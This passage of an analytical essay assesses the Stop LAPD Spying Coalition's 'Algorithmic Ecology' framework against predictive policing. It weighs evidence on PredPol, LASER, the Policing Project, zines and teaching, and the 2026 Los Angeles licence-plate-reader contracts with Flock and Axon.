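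That second email is good evidence for the coalition's charge, since it proposes changing the marketing but not the function. But Ferguson had also warned that an arrest in a predicted area marks the place as "hot" and so brings police back, and he praised The Markup's investigation. He may have wanted police to use their data to scrutinize their own officers. The quoted passages are too short to show what his motives were.

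The coalition's other main target is the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University whose funders include Microsoft, Amazon, ShotSpotter and the body-camera maker Axon. The LAPD hired it in 2017 to work on body-camera policies. According to the LPE Project essay, the department later paid Axon $36 million for equipment and data services. The coalition also says the nonprofit's founder, Barry Friedman, offered in 2020 to help police "overcome the negative perceptions of tech."

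The Policing Project has a serious conflict of interest because it takes money from companies whose products it helps to regulate, though it discloses Microsoft's support on its website. The coalition does not show that the money changed the Policing Project's advice, or that the LAPD would otherwise have bought fewer cameras.

### Audits, repair and removal

Evidence of bias has helped to end some programmes. Chicago's "heat list", which scored people on their risk of involvement in violent crime, ended in 2019 after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. In Los Angeles, the inspector general's audit and the coalition's records requests did much to discredit LASER and PredPol. The coalition itself points out in its LPE Project essay that nearly half the people LASER targeted were Black, in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population.

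*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, including PredPol. In 24 cases, at least one user had abandoned the system, but this is not a success rate because the researchers chose well-documented cases. Large audits were highly effective at getting algorithms abandoned. Many owners tried to repair an algorithm before giving it up, and in those cases repair did not prevent removal, though it may have delayed it. Other findings support the coalition's position. Repairs did not address harms that came from an algorithm's existence, and abandoned technologies sometimes reappeared in new products.

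In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that "algorithmic reformism" ignores the power structures around algorithms and has largely failed, but he treats it as one of several strategies that are weak alone and work better together. This view seems to fit the Los Angeles campaign better than the coalition's own theory does, since the campaign combined abolitionist demands with an official audit.

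### What people do with evidence of bias

For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about a crime prediction algorithm that no police department had yet deployed. Seven were from community organizations, six were researchers, and five were in or close to the public sector, including two police officers. The algorithm's developers had reported that arrests rose with crime in wealthy areas, while arrests in poor areas fell without a matching fall in crime. They took this as a sign of biased enforcement and recommended reallocating patrols according to need.

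The interviewees drew very different conclusions. Some researchers and officials wanted to distribute patrols better. One officer denied any bias, saying, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." A member of a community organization said police should not use the tool at all, and others wanted to address segregation and poverty instead. The sample is small, but it shows that police as well as their critics can use evidence of bias, as the coalition fears. It also shows that people can accept such evidence without concluding that the tool should be fixed.

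The disagreement is partly about whether a patrol is a burden or a service. In their penalty, the Indianapolis researchers treat heavy patrols in Black and Hispanic areas as a burden to share out, while Macdonald called the same patrols protection. Under the Chicago developers' proposal, fairness could mean more police in poor neighbourhoods. The coalition answers the question with its first premise, that policing itself is the harm. Someone who rejects that premise has a reason to care about who gets the patrols, and some evidence that patrols help. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found that algorithm-directed patrols reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction.

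Residents do not all share the coalition's view either. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2019 interviews in Milwaukee with 60 people who had first tried an interactive crime map. They were 39 community members, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven police employees. Most of the community members and technical participants were sceptical. They worried that police would use such maps to over-police certain neighbourhoods or raise money from fines, and one described a feedback loop unprompted. But several community members thought the maps would help them choose a home or a school district, and one was willing to share personal data to keep the maps current.

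People can use a map to choose a home without wanting police to patrol by it, so these answers are weak evidence of support for predictive policing. They do count against the coalition's assertion that "our people do not want to be surveilled", if "our people" means residents in general. However, nearly half of the Milwaukee participants were 21 or younger, and the researchers did not set out to recruit the people police stop most often.

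## How the framework has been used in organizing and teaching

The two groups turned the framework into a zine so that other people could draw maps for their own campaigns. They explain in Broken Pencil that each page has questions about an algorithm or any other technology, and that the back is a blank map on which readers arrange their answers. Unlike their earlier zines against PredPol, this one lets readers choose a technology and build the case against it themselves, although the questions tend to assume that such a case exists.

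The groups prefer zines to flyers because they find zines more engaging and think people are more likely to keep them and pass them on. Zine fairs also reach people who would never attend a protest outside police headquarters. The groups give no figures for any of this.

Activists had been using zines for years. The academic article *AI, Big Data, and Surveillance Zines as Forms of Community Healthcare* discusses the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's 2020 zines alongside *A People's Guide to AI* (2018) and five zines that the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition had produced since 2009. A newer zine, *AI for Whose Good?*, by Free Radicals co-founder Sophie Wang and sociologist Taylor M. Cruz, lists the Algorithmic Ecology as a resource for readers who want to learn more.

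### The 2022 workshop and its four campaigns

Free Radicals also taught the framework at the Allied Media Conference, a US gathering for activists who work with media and technology. The organizers almost certainly scheduled the workshop for Friday 1 July 2022. Oulmane gives the date as "Friday 1 June", without a year, but 1 June 2022 was a Wednesday, and a companion interview by Oulmane puts another session in the same series on Thursday 30 June at the 2022 conference.

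The plan was to begin with PredPol as a worked example, along with the racial history of surveillance and stories of communities that had resisted it. Participants would then draw their own maps. The announcement says that past collaborators had used the framework to map their fights against Palantir, bail reform, gang databases and FOSTA-SESTA, a pair of US laws from 2018 that make online platforms liable for content related to sex work. It does not name the collaborators, show their maps or say what they did with them. What other sources document is the background to each fight:

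- **Palantir.** Operation LASER, which relied on the company's software, had ended 11 months before the framework came out, so a map of Palantir would have been either a look back or part of a different campaign.
- **Bail reform.** Some reforms replace cash bail with software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. The fight was probably against scoring of this kind, since abolitionists would have little reason to defend cash bail.
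- **Gang databases.** The coalition spent years talking with people on the street about surveillance, including young people listed in these databases, according to LSE.
- **FOSTA-SESTA.** The Astraea Foundation, which supports LGBTQI activism, describes the laws as the first substantive change to Section 230, the 1996 provision that protected platforms from liability for what their users post. It treats content moderation as a form of policing that falls on sex workers.

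The list of algorithms includes two laws because, as the organizers told Oulmane, they use the word broadly to cover written policies and the structures that enforce them. This lets a group map a law the same way it maps software, but it also makes the framework less specific. The questions about who wrote the rules and who benefits would suit almost any policy, while a question about code would help with only some.

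The coalition's session at the conference, "Data Driven Policing on Stolen Land", used interactive tools to connect participants' experiences with the companies, nonprofits and universities that work with police. Matyos Kidane, one of its organizers, said that people in Los Angeles "inextricably link police with safety", and called this a big obstacle. He hoped participants would leave with a "reaffirmation" that police and corporations were targeting them. That could encourage people who have been stopped repeatedly and told they are imagining a pattern. But people at a workshop with this aim are unlikely to notice mistakes in a map of these connections, because they have little reason to argue that a connection is weak.

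### From algorithms to land: *Automating Banishment*

The fullest extension of the framework is the coalition's own November 2021 report on land, *Automating Banishment*. It states that its analysis builds on the 2018 report about predictive policing, and describes the Algorithmic Ecology as the tool that came between the two reports.

The report in effect puts land at the centre of the map, whereas the PredPol example starts from an algorithm and works outwards to developers and property owners. It examines how police help to clear, contain or neglect the people living on that land, and PredPol is one instrument among several. Melendez, in *Building Power Against the Stalker State*, lists Operation LASER and the Citywide Nuisance Abatement Program among the others, and says the report looks closely at Skid Row and South Central. An organizer who starts from land can therefore include evictions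 and camping bans that involve no prediction.

Melendez's own project continued this work in partnership with the coalition, through an institute at UCLA. UCLA, which appears on the PredPol map as a developer and investor, also hosted research with the software's opponents. A useful map therefore needs to name the department or foundation involved, because a single "UCLA" entry would hide that difference.

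The coalition also applied the analysis outside Los Angeles. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid in 2020. In the introduction that Black Agenda Report published, the coalition says the raid was part of a "Place-Based Investigation" programme that police used to banish Black residents from gentrifying areas. The coalition cites no record there showing that redevelopment motivated the raid, and a programme can operate in a gentrifying area without serving the people who profit from redevelopment. If the claim is right, the case is an important parallel because it connects policing by location to redevelopment in a second city.

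More than two dozen people and several organizations planned, researched, drafted and edited the report over 15 months, according to the Western Regional Advocacy Project. They worked through the coalition's Land and Policing Working Group. Residents could recognize places and practices in an LAPD patrol map that an outside researcher might miss, and other people can check the documents.

The coalition says in Black Agenda Report that it obtained and analysed the LASER and PredPol records used in the report only after both programmes had ended. It wanted the report to help people fight the programme that replaced them. The coalition still teaches the use of records requests. At its general meeting on 18 August 2026, members discussed the history of these requests in their campaigns and how to file one, according to its *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026).

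### In the classroom

Northwestern University's course "Computing, Ethics, and Society" has devoted a lesson to the framework at least three times. The course's lesson page, *Algorithmic Ecology*, lists the original 2020 post as the only required reading for 30 January 2024. Optional readings covered facial recognition in schools, software that monitors students during exams, and Israel's use of facial recognition on Palestinians. They also included a tutorial for Teachable Machine, a Google tool that lets beginners train a simple model.

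The lesson ran again on 23 April 2024 with the same required reading. The optional list on *Algorithmic Ecology* focused more on war. It kept the report on Palestinians and added news articles about facial recognition and AI targeting in Gaza, along with a 2017 study of how ideology shaped a discussion of drone warfare in an engineering ethics class. That study suits the framework well because it prompts students to examine the assumptions in their own classroom as well as those behind a product.

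By 2026 the lesson was part of a unit on "Critical Race Code Studies" in a three-week summer version of the course. The schedule for *Computing, Ethics, & Society* (2026) places it on 30 June, the day after students read the introduction to Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, on how technology can reproduce racism, and the day before a reading from Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice*. The framework's abolitionist creators might not have chosen to place it between an account of the problem and a discussion of how to design things differently.

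An assignment called "Scaffold 2" was due on the day of the 2026 lesson, but the schedule does not describe it. None of the three listings shows whether students drew maps. A class that only read the post would have learned about the coalition's argument without practising the method that the zine and workshops were meant to teach.

### Whether the tool works

No study has measured the framework's effect on campaigns or students. The academic article on surveillance zines analyses the booklets' contents but not what readers did afterwards. In Broken Pencil, the groups asked readers to say whether the zine was useful in their own fights, but most replies to an open invitation would come from people who liked the zine.

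The repeated lessons at Northwestern are a modest sign that instructors find the framework worth teaching. The list of four campaigns is weaker evidence because it comes from a workshop announcement and includes no results.

Testing the tool would not be very difficult. An instructor could give half a class the blank map and the other half an ordinary case study of PredPol, then ask everyone to analyse an unfamiliar system. Graders who did not know which students had used the map could count the relevant institutions each student found and check how well the student supported the connections. To test the tool in campaigns, a researcher could record a group's intended targets before and after a workshop, then return a year later to see whether pursuing the new targets had produced results.

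### Los Angeles in 2026

The framework implies that a technology the police drop will return in another form. This seems to have happened in Los Angeles in 2026 with automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars. The coalition's notices about the dispute do not mention the Algorithmic Ecology, so the case is a test of the framework rather than an example of its use.

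The LAPD's three-year contract with Flock Safety, which operates 138 license plate readers on poles around the city, expired on 11 July. The department stopped working with Flock over concerns about how the company used the data, but said it would negotiate a new agreement with stronger protections. Activists had been pressing the department, according to *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* (Fajardo, 2026). Khan warned of "a road map for mass deportation" (ABC7, *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract*, 2026). The LAPD replied that it had not used Flock's cameras to help federal immigration enforcement.

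Three days after the contract expired, the Police Commission approved the inspector general's recommendation to install no new plate readers and sign no related contracts until the city had gathered more public input and reassessed its vendors. In the two months of 2025 that the inspector general studied, alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles, and a separate set of alerts led to 68 stops and 74 arrests, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the cars police would have found without the alerts.

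The coalition did not treat the lapse as a victory. "We know LAPD won't stop trying to surveil us," it wrote in *DATA DRIVEN POLICING* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 25 August. At that meeting, members discussed widening their campaign to real-time crime centers, which they call "spy hubs" fed by plate readers and other live data, according to the coalition's *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026). NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that the software behind these centers lets police combine immense amounts of data. If the LAPD can feed such a center with data from several vendors, removing one vendor's cameras will do little to weaken it.

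On 22 September, ten weeks after backing the pause, the commission approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. It covers more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras that read license plates, as well as body cameras, Tasers and software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. The commission also approved a free three-month trial of Axon plate readers on streetlights. LAPD officials said the department had strengthened its privacy rules and that the contract would be the template for all plate-reader vendors, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026).

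When the streetlight trial then reached the city council, Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted to send it back to the commission until the city had an independent audit of past data use, oversight of data sharing and tighter limits on access. MyNewsLA's *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the council voted nine to six in favour of his proposal on 27 October, one vote short of the ten he needed. The trial could therefore go ahead in the west San Fernando Valley. Bob Blumenfield, the area's councilman, said his constituents had been asking for plate readers because neighbouring districts already had them.

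The coalition was right that the LAPD would keep expanding its surveillance, but this was easy to predict because the department had never given up plate readers. Axon and Motorola also supplied them while Flock's contract was in force, and the police chief called the technology "very valuable" even as he announced the break with Flock. Only the agreement with Flock lapsed. Blumenfield's account also suggests that the cameras spread because many residents want them, which is a simpler explanation than the survival of a whole ecology.

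The Axon contract is better evidence for the coalition's view of reform. Complaints about Flock's handling of data led to new privacy rules, and officials then cited those rules to support a much larger purchase. But the LAPD might have bought the equipment anyway, since the contract also replaces thousands of body cameras. And the people demanding safeguards came closer than anyone to stopping the streetlight trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such demands only help the police.

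In the latest decision, by contrast, Council District 13, which Soto-Martinez represents, declined a donation of plate readers for Western Avenue and is considering cameras without that technology, according to LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026). If the district installs ordinary cameras, a supporter of the framework could say that surveillance had returned in another form, while a sceptic could say that organizers had kept plate readers off the street. The framework could settle this disagreement only if it specified in advance what counts as a return and how soon it should happen.
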